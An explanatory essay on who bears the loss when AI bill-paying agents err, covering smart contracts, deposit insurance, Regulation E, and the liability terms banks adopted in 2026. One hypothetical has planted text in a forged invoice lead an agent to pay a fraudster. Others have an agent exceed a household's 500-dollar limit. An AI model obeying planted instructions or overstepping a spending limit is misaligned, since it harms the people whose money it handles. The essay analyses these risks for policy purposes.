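A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers. It can hold digital money and release it only under conditions set in its code. For example, it might release at most 500 dollars' worth of a digital currency a month, and only to three addresses. The agent, the provider and a bank can't override these limits unless the code allows changes or someone controls enough of the network to rewrite the ledger. Anyone can read the rules in advance and check afterwards that the contract followed them.

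The guarantee covers what the code does, which may differ from what its programmers intended. In 2016 an attacker found a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and withdrew about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency through steps that the code allowed. A contract can also act only on what is recorded on the ledger. If it holds a builder's fee in escrow until the roof is finished, somebody has to report that the roof is finished, and the contract will pay out even if the report is false. The household would also have to take the money out of its bank account and convert it first, which is a lot of trouble for a plain monthly cap that a bank can already enforce.

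### What the cryptography rests on

Signed mandates, attestation, proofs of computation and smart contracts all depend on cryptography, and so do most secure tokens. Their guarantees are only partly mathematical. A typical security proof shows that nobody can forge a signature if a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any computer to solve in practice. For the schemes in common use, nobody has proved that the problem is that hard. Cryptographers believe it because able people have tried to solve the problem for decades and failed.

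Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement in December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the United States adopted to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

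The statement says that in cryptography "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Like any record of surviving attacks, this one covers only the attackers who have tried so far. It is far longer than any AI agent's record, and it still makes sense to rely on a good signature scheme much more than on a model's resistance to prompt injection. But the cryptographic limits that were supposed to hold whatever the agent's model does depend on what other models can discover.

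Because the companies haven't named any algorithms, an outsider can't tell whether the signatures on a given payment mandate are affected. If someone learned to forge them, the damage would extend to old mandates, since a forger could backdate one and a household could no longer prove that it hadn't signed. Providers can reduce the risk by adopting the post-quantum standards now and making their signature schemes quick to replace.

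The 500-dollar bills account is less exposed. The bank would refuse a forged mandate for 5,000 dollars, even one with a perfect signature, because the account holds only 500. To get around that limit, the forger would also need access to the savings account or the bank's own records, so it makes sense for the household to keep the cap even if its provider offers every cryptographic proof available.

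## Deposit insurance and what happens when a firm fails

A cap on the bills account protects the household's savings from its agent, but the 20,000 dollars are still in a bank, and banks sometimes fail. Few households worry about this, because deposit insurance guarantees that depositors get their money back, up to a limit, if their bank fails. The guarantee usually comes from a public body. Hedges, in *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, lists deposit insurance, face-to-face service and regulation among the things that have long protected banks' standing with their customers.

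### Why a sound bank can fail

Banks let depositors withdraw at any time, but they lend most of the money for years. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) describes this as a mismatch, since a bank can't quickly sell its loans at a good price.

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with 1,000 dollars each. The bank is sound, because its loans will bring in the full 100,000 dollars if it holds them until the borrowers repay, but a buyer today would pay only 80,000. If every depositor withdraws today, the bank has to sell the loans, and it pays people in the order they arrive. The first 80 get 1,000 dollars each and the last 20 get nothing.

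Each depositor's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. If she expects them all to stay, she can stay too and collect her interest. If she expects 40 to leave, staying looks worse, because the bank would have to sell loans worth 50,000 dollars to raise the 40,000 it owes them. That would leave 50,000 for the remaining 60 depositors, or 833 dollars each. If she expects everyone to leave, staying gets her nothing, while joining the queue gives her an 80% chance of full repayment.

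Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, built a model of this situation and found two stable outcomes. In one, only the people who need cash withdraw. In the other, everyone withdraws because everyone expects a run. Anything that all the depositors notice, such as a run at another bank, could tip them from the first outcome into the second, and it "need not be anything fundamental about the bank's condition". The run itself destroys value. In the example it costs depositors 20,000 dollars, and in a real economy the bank may also call in loans that were paying for unfinished factories.

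A bank can defend itself by stopping withdrawals after a certain number. Depositors who know this have less reason to rush, because the bank will stop paying before it has sold everything at a loss. In the model, this works perfectly only if the bank knows in advance how many people will need cash. If it guesses too low, it turns away people who need their money for expenses such as rent.

A guarantee avoids that problem. If the government promises to make up any shortfall, the last person in the queue is as sure of getting 1,000 dollars as the first, so nobody has a reason to queue. The bank keeps its loans, the borrowers repay 100,000 dollars, and the government pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig write that if the promise of insurance is credible, "the promise will not need to be fulfilled". A private insurer would need 20,000 dollars in reserve to make the same promise about this one bank,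 and far more to make it about every bank in a panic. A government can tax or create money, so people may believe its promise even when it has set aside much less.

Most banks that fail aren't healthy, unlike the bank in the model. Correia, Luck and Verner, in *Failing Banks*, studied more than 5,000 American bank failures since the 1860s and found that losses had usually been mounting for years beforehand. Even with the guarantee, someone has to pay for those losses.

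### How the American scheme works

More than 9,000 American banks failed in the four years before 1934. Congress responded with the Banking Act of 1933, which created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Coverage began in January 1934 with a limit of 2,500 dollars per depositor, and only nine insured banks failed that year. The limit is now 250,000 dollars per depositor, per bank and per type of ownership, so it easily covers the household's savings. Other countries followed. The Cato Institute counts 20 countries with explicit schemes when Diamond and Dybvig's paper appeared and 87 two decades later.

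The American fund held $161.1 billion at the end of June 2026 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Most of its income comes from bank premiums, and riskier banks pay higher rates. In the first quarter of the year, premiums brought in $3.1 billion and interest another $1.2 billion (FDIC, 2026). Annual premiums come to about 11 cents per $100 of insured deposits, or roughly $23 for the household's $20,000.

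The fund is small compared with what it guarantees. The FDIC reported in August that the fund had risen to 1.48% of insured deposits as of June, or $296 for the household's $20,000. The law sets a minimum of 1.35%, and the FDIC's long-run target is 2%, according to RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). A fund this small is enough in most years because few banks fail and their failures usually cost it little. Sanneh (2026), in *Fifth bank fails in 2026 as drip of small-bank closures continues*, reported that the August failure of Tioga-Franklin Savings Bank would cost the fund an estimated $5.5 million. In a bad year the FDIC can borrow up to $100 billion from the Treasury, and the United States government backs insured deposits with its full faith and credit.

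The FDIC manages bank failures as well as repaying depositors. When a bank is close to failing, the FDIC confidentially invites other banks to bid for it. The authority that licensed the bank then closes it, usually on a Friday, and puts the FDIC in control of its assets. Usually another bank takes over the deposits and reopens the branches by Monday, and customers' cards and standing orders keep working. If no bank makes a good enough offer, the FDIC pays insured depositors directly, normally within a few days. The law generally requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs the insurance fund least. Depositors with more than the insured limit wait for a share of the money raised from the failed bank's assets, and shareholders usually get nothing.

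This means the household can still pay its rent on the first of the month. A cheque for 20,000 dollars three months later would protect it much less.

### What the guarantee does to banks

Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a bank has 100,000 dollars of deposits and 5,000 dollars of its owners' money. It can make a bet that gains 15,000 dollars or loses 25,000 with equal probability. The bet loses 5,000 dollars on average. But the owners can lose only the 5,000 they put in, so on average they gain 5,000. If the bet fails, the insurance fund pays the remaining 20,000 dollars. Uninsured depositors who understood the bet would withdraw their money or demand much more interest, but insured depositors have no reason to care.

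Diamond and Dybvig left this problem out of their model by assuming that the bank's investments carried no risk. They expected that real deposit insurance would also require bank regulation. The problem became expensive in the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many savings institutions that were already insolvent used insured deposits to gamble on property. FDIC economists later estimated that the cleanup cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

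In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) looked for the same effect in 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. They found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely, especially where coverage was generous and the government ran the scheme. The effect was weaker in countries with good legal institutions and regulation. Countries with shaky banks may be more likely to adopt insurance, which could produce the same pattern. The result held up when the economists tried to correct for this, but it is hard to rule out completely with country-level data.

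Later evidence is more favourable to insurance. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) found that generous deposit insurance was associated with riskier banks before the 2008 financial crisis but with safer ones during it. Over the whole period the harm outweighed the benefit, and good supervision reduced the harm. A government that extended a similar guarantee to another industry without good supervision might therefore make that industry more dangerous.

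### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, which kept payroll and investors' money in accounts with balances far above the insurance limit. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books, a gap nearly as large as its shareholders' equity.

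On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Several venture capital funds told the start-ups they had financed to withdraw their money. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday, together about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank that day. In 2008, depositors took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail.

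This was only partly the kind of run that Diamond and Dybvig described. Depositors rushed because others were rushing, but they also had good reason to doubt that the bank could repay everyone.

The FDIC first announced that Silicon Valley Bank's insured depositors would have their money by Monday and that uninsured depositors would get part of theirs within a week. Over the weekend, officials began to fear runs at other banks, and New York's regulator closed Signature Bank. On Sunday the government used an exception that lets the FDIC spend more than the cheapest method requires when a failure threatens the whole financial system. Every depositor at both banks got all their money back. The FDIC later estimated that covering the uninsured depositors had cost $16.3 billion, which it recovered through a special charge on mostly large banks.

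In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. Michael Barr, who led the review, first blamed the bank's managers. But he also found that supervisors had failed to see how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did see. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Barr also blamed looser rules and a change in the Fed's supervisory approach.

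The rescue probably made large depositors less careful, since they can now hope for the same treatment if another bank fails. The underlying weakness also remains. American banks' paper losses on securities reached $486 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized Losses* (2026).

AI agents may make deposits move even faster. Hedges quotes the bank analyst Tom Brown, who expects agents to move spare cash between banks to gain 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points in interest. On the household's savings, that is $10 to $20 a year, which most people wouldn't bother to move their money for. Insurance removes the household's reason to flee a weak bank, but it doesn't stop an agent from moving the money to get a better rate. If many agents run on the same model, they may all move deposits at the same time.

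### What deposit insurance leaves out, and the case of Synapse

Deposit insurance covers only the failure of an insured bank. The dishonest banker's depositors got their money back only because his bank failed. If a fraudster tricks a customer into sending him 1,900 dollars, the insurance pays nothing because the bank hasn't failed, although payment law may entitle the customer to a refund. Deposit insurance also doesn't cover a bill that someone pays twice by mistake, a fall in the value of a bond fund (even one the customer bought from the bank), or the failure of a company that looks like a bank but isn't one.

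Synapse Financial Technologies connected consumer apps, such as the savings app Yotta, to banks. Customers saw their balance in the app and read that an FDIC-insured bank held the money. The banks held it in large pooled accounts and relied on Synapse's records to show how much belonged to each customer.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The following month Evolve Bank & Trust, one of its main partners, lost access to Synapse's systems and froze customers' accounts. More than 100,000 people could not reach about $265 million. The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, as trustee. She compared the records and found that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than the total of customers' balances. The banks disagreed about where the money had gone, and Synapse had too little left to pay for a full investigation.

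The FDIC paid nothing, because no bank had failed. The customers had taken "FDIC-insured" to mean that their balances were protected, but the insurance applied only if the bank collapsed. Even then, it would have reached them only if reliable records showed who owned what. CNBC reported in November 2024 that one Yotta customer with more than $280,000 in her account had been offered $500.

A partial public remedy came later. In August 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, proposed a settlement with Synapse that included a one-dollar penalty. The bureau can use penalties from all its cases to compensate victims of any company it has penalised, so even a one-dollar penalty can make Synapse's customers eligible for compensation.

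The household with the bill-paying agent avoids this danger because its savings stay in its own name at the bank. If a provider instead asks users to load money into a "wallet" in its app, they may have to rely on the provider's records, as Yotta's customers relied on Synapse's.

### When the provider fails

Deposit insurance covers insolvency, the typical way a bank fails its depositors. Users of an AI agent are more likely to lose money because the agent takes a wrong action, such as paying a forged invoice or renewing an overpriced policy, while the bank and usually the provider stay in business. Deposit insurance extended unchanged to providers would therefore cover few of the losses that users are likely to suffer.

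Providers can still go bankrupt, and their users would then face problems more like those of a bank's customers. The household's savings would be safe at its own bank, but the agent might stop working without warning, and the car insurance could lapse as a result. If the provider owed the household a refund for an earlier mistake, the household would have to claim it alongside the other creditors. The provider's servers would still hold years of the household's bills and possibly its payment credentials.

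Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, went through ordinary bankruptcy, which it announced on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. Investors had once valued the company at more than a billion dollars, and it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots. Its assets included users' chats, some of them presumably very private, and TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to their sale. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. It says the service will keep running and the buyer will get users' data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

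That is a better result for users than an abrupt shutdown, but it happened because someone wanted to buy a working platform. The main purpose of a bankruptcy sale is to raise money for creditors, and no authority was responsible for keeping the service running for customers, as the FDIC is for banks. The attorneys general could object, and a court can appoint an ombudsman to advise it on privacy, but neither can take over the company and run it. About seven weeks also passed between the announcement and a winning bid, whereas the FDIC usually transfers a bank over a weekend. In seven weeks without a bill-paying agent, at least one month's rent, electricity and insurance would come due.

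Bankruptcy stops creditors from racing each other to collect, a protection Diamond and Dybvig compare to a bank's suspension of withdrawals. Suppose a faulty update makes 100,000 agents pay a $140 electricity bill twice. The provider has promised refunds, so it owes $14 million, but it has only $5 million. Without bankruptcy, the first 35,700 users to complain would get all their money back and the rest would get none. In bankruptcy, all the users would share the money, getting at most $50 each. They might wait a year or more, and lenders with security over the company's assets would be paid first.

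Rules for closing a provider without harming its users, known as a resolution regime, could borrow quite a lot from banking. Large banks must plan for their own orderly failure, although the FDIC has proposed requiring less in these plans (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). A provider's plan could set aside enough money to run its agents for 60 days after a failure. It could also require the provider to transfer each user's standing instructions and payment history to a successor the user chooses, and to delete the data of anyone who doesn't want to move.

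Technology can do some of this without a regulator. If the agent pays with a credential issued by the household's bank, the bank can cancel it the same day, even if the provider has failed. A standard file format would make it easier to move instructions to another agent, but someone would still have to pay to keep the servers running in the meantime.

### Could a public fund cover agents' mistakes?

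A government could set up such a fund, but it would work differently from deposit insurance. Depositors who believe in a guarantee don't rush to withdraw their money, so the guarantee prevents some of the losses it covers. A fund that covered wrong payments wouldn't prevent them, because an agent that misreads an invoice will misread it whether or not the fund exists. The fund would have to pay every time. It might also cause more errors, because providers would have less reason to test their agents and users less reason to check them. Some users would also be tempted to send money to a friend and claim it was a mistake.

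The fund would also have trouble deciding what to pay. A regulator's closure of a bank is public, and the bank's ledger normally shows what each depositor is owed. With a disputed payment like the builder's $1,900, someone would first have to decide whether there had been an error.

The fund would also have to set a premium. Suppose each household makes 48 payments a year and the average error costs 150 dollars. If agents get one payment in 1,000 wrong, the fund needs 7.20 dollars a year from each household. At an error rate of 3.75%, which is the 95% upper bound after 80 tasks without a money error, it needs 270 dollars. Eighty tasks are too few to set a sensible premium, and each new model might change the right amount.

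The biggest threat to the fund would be correlated failure, in which many agents fail at once because they share a model, an update or a weakness. If one attack emptied the bills accounts of a fifth of these households, at $500 each, the fund would owe $100 million, or almost fourteen years of income at $7.20 per household a year. If it emptied their savings accounts instead, at $20,000 each, the fund would owe $4 billion.

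These figures suggest that the fund could cover only agents that work under a spending cap enforced by a bank, and could pay no more than the cap. Providers would have to pay premiums that rise with their agents' errors and bear the first part of every loss. The fund's managers would need to see payment logs, require new tests after an update and withdraw cover from careless providers. The fund would also need a line of credit from the state in case many losses occur in the same year.

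Even on those terms, the argument for using public money is weaker than it is for banks. A bank run can spread to other banks and cut off lending to people who had nothing to do with the first bank. A mistaken payment mostly hurts one household, and private insurers may be able to cover ordinary mistakes. The argument would be much stronger if a few providers handled bill payments for tens of millions of households, because one bad update could then leave landlords and electricity companies across the country unpaid in the same week.

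A narrower fund that covered only provider bankruptcies looks much more practical. Britain has long had a similar scheme for package holidays. Travel firms pay a small contribution for each customer they book, and when a firm fails, the scheme brings home customers who are abroad and refunds those who haven't left. A fund for AI agents could pay the refunds that a bankrupt provider had already agreed to and keep its agents running while users moved to another provider. It would not have to judge whether an agent had been right to pay a builder. But it would need a reliable record, outside the provider's control, of what the provider owed each user, which Synapse's customers turned out to lack.

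## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

Few people ever need deposit insurance, but many more find a payment on their statement that they didn't make. Legal rules then divide the loss between the customer and the bank. The same rules apply when an AI agent sends a household's money to the wrong place, although legislators wrote many of them decades before such software existed.

### The American rules for bank payments

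Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation E and publishes an official commentary on the regulation. The Act and Regulation E cover debit cards, online bill payments and most other electronic payments from a consumer's account, though generally not bank wires.

The Act mainly protects customers against unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. But if the customer gave that person the "card, code, or other means of access", the transfer falls outside the definition, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use the account. The commentary applies this exception to people who exceed their permission. If a woman gives her brother her debit card and code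 so that he can withdraw 40 dollars, and he withdraws 400, she bears the whole loss.

When a transfer does count as unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it.

| When the customer reports | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone has her card or code | 50 dollars |
| Later than that, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that first shows the problem | 500 dollars |
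| After those 60 days | No limit on later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented |

Suppose a thief takes 300 dollars from the household's account, and the theft appears on a statement the bank sends on 1 March. The household leaves its statements to the agent and doesn't notice. If the thief takes the other 19,700 dollars on 5 May, five days after the deadline, the household could lose all 19,700. A household that stops reading its statements because it has an agent gives up part of its legal protection.

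Carelessness does not raise the limits. In the commentary's example, a customer who writes her PIN on her card has the same protection as anyone else. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. It must investigate within ten business days, or generally within 45 days if it puts the money back in her account in the meantime.

The Act also bars agreements that waive customers' rights under it, and the commentary adds that no agreement may make a customer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. These limits help customers only if the transfer counts as unauthorised, so a bank that wants customers to pay for their agents' mistakes has to argue that the customers authorised the transfers.

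### Credit cards and British bank transfers

American credit cards come under a different law, which since 1970 has capped a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at 50 dollars, however late she reports it. She can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that differ from what the seller agreed to supply, usually by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. She needn't pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Speakers at a bankers' conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) pointed out that these extra grounds matter for shopping agents. If a household approves an agent's purchase of a boiler that never comes, it can still dispute the credit card charge. If the agent paid by bank transfer, Regulation E gives no similar right.

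The lent-card problem also arises in credit card law, where use is unauthorised only if the user lacked even apparent authority. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder has given others good reason to think that person is allowed to use the card. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems*, a federal appeals case from 1991, a company had let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights, and he charged about 89,000 dollars of fuel for other flights. The court held the company liable because fuel sellers had no way of knowing about the restriction.

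Britain gives scam victims more protection than the United States does. An American who is tricked into sending money to a fraudster usually has no claim under Regulation E, because she initiated the transfer. The British call this authorised push payment fraud, and until 2024 its victims depended largely on a voluntary code that some banks had signed. Since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. A bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable.

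If a customer did not authorise a payment at all, older British rules require her bank to refund it, less up to £35, by the end of the next business day. The bank must also refund her first if the payment went through a payment initiation service, a regulated firm that orders payments from a customer's account at her request. The bank then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault.

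### Four wrong payments

Suppose the household has a US bank account and has given its online banking login to an outside provider's agent. The agent can go wrong in several ways that look alike on a bank statement but differ legally.

The agent might misread an instruction and pay a builder 1,900 dollars instead of a 190-dollar deposit. The builder owes the household 1,710 dollars, but he has spent it and gone out of business. The household gave the agent its means of access, so the exception seems to apply, and the bank followed the instructions it received. The household's lawyer could point out that the exception concerns a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. That argument doesn't help the household much, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the customer initiated it. If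 the agent isn't a person, it is easy to see it as a tool that the household used to make the payment itself. If the relevant person is instead the provider, the exception applies again, because the household gave the provider access.

The agent might instead interpret its instructions correctly but exceed them. The household has told it never to spend more than 500 dollars without asking, and it pays the 1,900-dollar invoice anyway. This case resembles the brother with the debit card, and the commentary supports the bank more clearly here than in any of the other cases. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker, so a court could decline to extend it to software. But the Act protects a bank that follows the commentary in good faith, which further weakens the household's position.

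The result might change if the household had set the limit with the bank. Suppose the bank had issued a token that allowed payments of up to 500 dollars, but its systems let a payment of 1,900 dollars through. The household could argue that it had never given the agent the means to make that payment, and that the bank had made the error.

In the third case, a fraudster plants instructions in a forged invoice, and the agent follows them and sends him 450 dollars. This case is the most open to legal dispute. The household would argue that the thief initiated the transfer, using the agent as his instrument. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the thief got the means of access from the customer by fraud, and in 2021 the bureau confirmed that this includes tricking her into revealing a login. The household could also cite *Ognibene v. Citibank*, a New York case from 1981. A man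 at a cash machine watched Ognibene type his code, borrowed his card on the pretext of testing another machine, and withdrew 400 dollars. The court ordered the bank to repay Ognibene because he had never given the man his code.

The bank would answer that the thief never had the customer's login. He fooled the party that did, much as a con artist might fool a bookkeeper into paying a false invoice, and that looks more like a bookkeeper's mistake than a stolen card. If "initiated" could be read only one way, I think the bank would have the better argument on the current text. But a court that looked at who caused the payment and who profited could reasonably find for the household.

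Finally, a hacker might steal the household's login from the provider's servers and send himself 5,000 dollars. Here the text favours the household. The hacker is a person other than the customer, he had no authority, and the household got no benefit. The exception covers only someone the customer gave access to, and she gave it to the provider. If she reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, she should lose at most 50 dollars. The bank could argue that she took this risk by sharing her login against its rules, but that sounds very much like the carelessness that banks must disregard under the commentary. The bank's argument would be stronger if the thief worked for the provider, since the household did give the provider access.

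Paying by credit card, or living in Britain, would change some of these answers.

| What went wrong | American credit card | British bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction | Probably authorised, though the household can dispute a charge that differs from what the seller agreed | No fraud, so the reimbursement scheme doesn't apply |
| It exceeds a stated limit | The issuer can argue apparent authority, as in the pilot's case | Depends on whether the household consented to this particular payment |
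| Planted text makes it pay a thief | The household can dispute the charge if it gets nothing in return | Arguably either unauthorised or a reimbursable fraud |
| A hacker steals its stored credentials | At most 50 dollars | A refund less up to £35, unless sharing the login was gross negligence |

Britain protects customers better than America does when planted text causes an agent to pay wrongly, because it covers both unauthorised payments and authorised ones caused by fraud. The payment was unauthorised if the household didn't consent to it, and even if appointing the agent counted as consent, a fraudster still caused the payment. A British bank could reply that the scheme covers only fraudsters who deceive a consumer, and that this one deceived only the consumer's software.

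### What the banks did in October and November 2026

Banks had anticipated the problem. In autumn 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade body, held a symposium on consumer protection for payments by agents, which led to its paper *Agentic AI Payments*. Pressure grew in September 2026, when Meta launched a personal AI assistant called Muse.

Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that JPMorgan Chase acted first, saying on its third-quarter results call that it would block outside agents from client accounts until it had built its own tools to protect customers. On 14 October Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who was liable for payments the agents authorised. Citi said that it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, but that customers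 could still give some data-sharing firms read-only access. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that the broker Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

On 22 October the news site Axios reported that large banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts without the banks' permission. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills said that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. On 27 October Bank of America asked customers not to share their banking passwords with AI assistants.

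In November several banks addressed liability for AI agents' actions, as 송 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. PNC changed its terms on 18 November. In the same week, Citi updated its online agreement, and Citizens emailed customers to warn them that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did in their accounts. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. By the end of the month, the three largest banks were warning customers that they might have to pay for an agent's mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

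### How the terms differ

The new section in Citi's agreement (2026) is the most detailed. Citi cautions customers against using outside agents and reserves the right to block one at any time without notice. If a customer gives an agent her login anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by her, even if it contradicts her instructions. She is responsible for its misreadings and for anything it does beyond its authority. If the login is "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi also treats anything other people do with it as authorised by her.

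That last clause applies to the hacker in the fourth case, where the household's legal position is strongest. If Regulation E counts the theft as unauthorised, Citi can't make it authorised by contract. The agreement includes an exception for what the law otherwise permits in its sentence on misreadings and exceeded authority, but not in its sentence on leaked logins. A court would apply the Act either way, but a customer who reads the clause after a theft may well conclude that she has no claim and never make one.

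News reports drew attention to the new section's exemption for AI tools that Citi itself provides, but nothing in that section commits Citi to repaying customers for those tools' mistakes. Under another section of the agreement, any instruction given with a customer's login still counts as hers.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank's summary of its changes, uses more cautious wording. Requests that come through an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank can restrict or block some tools. The summary doesn't mention leaked logins or distinguish, as Citi does, between outside tools and the bank's own. A customer who lets someone else use her account is responsible for what that person does there, including through Wells Fargo's AI tools.

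Before AI agents became an issue, PNC already restricted shared logins for Zelle, a service for sending money to friends and family. An earlier version of its *Zelle Terms of Use* barred customers from giving their login to anyone else to use the service for them, except in situations such as legal guardianship or a power of attorney.

### The banks' reasons and the objections

The banks mainly argue that they can't vouch for software they have never tested. JPMorgan said there might be thousands of "rogue agents". Bank of America thinks a human should approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent developers so that customers can trace the money their agents move. Citi told reporters it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their logins. According to PYMNTS, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

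Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that agents could move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, to accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A household with 20,000 dollars in checking would earn an extra 640 to 980 dollars a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks 47 billion dollars a year, almost half their combined earnings. JPMorgan is also building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare money. The security concerns may still be valid, but the banks' commercial interest is a good reason not to let them settle the question alone.

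There are legal and practical objections to making the customer bear the loss. The financial news site Startup Fortune, which 송 summarises, said it is a stretch for a contract to treat the use of a stolen password as the customer's own instruction. Citi's terms also make customers responsible for monitoring their agents, but people use agents largely so that they don't have to watch every payment. The argument that banks can't control outside software applies at least as well to customers, since the provider chose the model, tested it and can change it. At a conference covered by PYMNTS, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

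Regulators had taken no public position by late November. Bank executives had raised the matter with the Federal Reserve, which declined to comment. However, Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. Officials also thought the law might need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when it goes wrong. No court appears to have ruled on how Regulation E applies to AI agents.

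### The same mistake with a different party behind it

Suppose two agents run on the same model, and both pay the builder 1,900 dollars instead of 190. One belongs to an outside provider, and the household gave it a login. The other is part of the bank's own app. With the outside agent, the bank carried out the instruction it received, to pay 1,900 dollars, so the household probably bears the loss. With the bank's agent, the household can argue that it told the bank to pay 190 dollars and the bank paid the wrong amount. The Act makes a bank liable for failing to transfer the correct amount when the customer has properly instructed it, and Citi accepts a similar liability in its agreement. A bank might answer that the instruction is whatever reaches its payment system. Still, the household has a serious claim against the bank for 1,710 dollars if the bank's agent made the mistake, and very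 little claim against the bank if the outside agent did.

So the user's risk depends on who has to cover the agent's mistakes as well as on how well the agent works. Lawmakers can therefore shift the loss without waiting for better software. Britain did this for fraud victims in 2024 by making banks cover most of their losses, although the scams themselves had not changed. The rule also gave banks more reason to stop suspicious payments.

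Regulation E may already cover some providers. It gives a company the same duties as a bank to investigate and refund if the company issues a means of access to a consumer's account and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A provider that gives its users a payment card or token might qualify. One that logs in with the user's banking credentials probably doesn't, so the provider with the cruder and riskier design may have fewer duties. Lawmakers could close that gap by applying the same duties to any firm whose agent moves a consumer's money.

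Signed mandates would make such a rule easier to apply because they help prove what the user agreed to, but they don't determine who pays. If the household has signed a limit of 500 dollars and the agent spends 1,900, the mandate proves that the agent exceeded its authority. Under the present commentary, the household, rather than its bank, bears the loss in that case. The mandate would be valuable evidence in a claim against the provider, but only if the provider's terms leave the household something to claim.

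The British rule for payment initiation services is a workable model. The bank would refund the household within a day or two, then recover the money from the provider if the agent was at fault. The household could pay its rent without first having to find out whether a forged invoice, a bad update or a stolen login had caused the loss. Banks would probably accept this arrangement only with providers they had vetted and that could show they had the money to repay them.

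## Escrow, collateral and insurance for agents' mistakes

A bank that refunds the household can recover the money from the provider only if the provider has it. Britain therefore requires payment initiation services to carry professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee. No general rule of that kind covers AI agent providers, many of which are young companies with few assets that a court could seize.

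### Liability without money behind it

A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a party has too little reason to prevent accidents, because it can't lose more than it owns. A party with 30,000 dollars treats an accident that costs others 100,000 dollars as if it cost them 30,000. If the accident happens, the victims also go partly unpaid.

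Suppose a provider with 5 million dollars in assets is about to release an update. The update has a 3% chance of containing a flaw that would cost users 25 million dollars, and another round of tests, at 150,000 dollars, would cut that chance to 1%. The tests would save users 500,000 dollars on average, so they are worth running. But the provider can't lose more than its 5 million dollars, so the tests would save it only 100,000 dollars on average, and it does better by skipping them.

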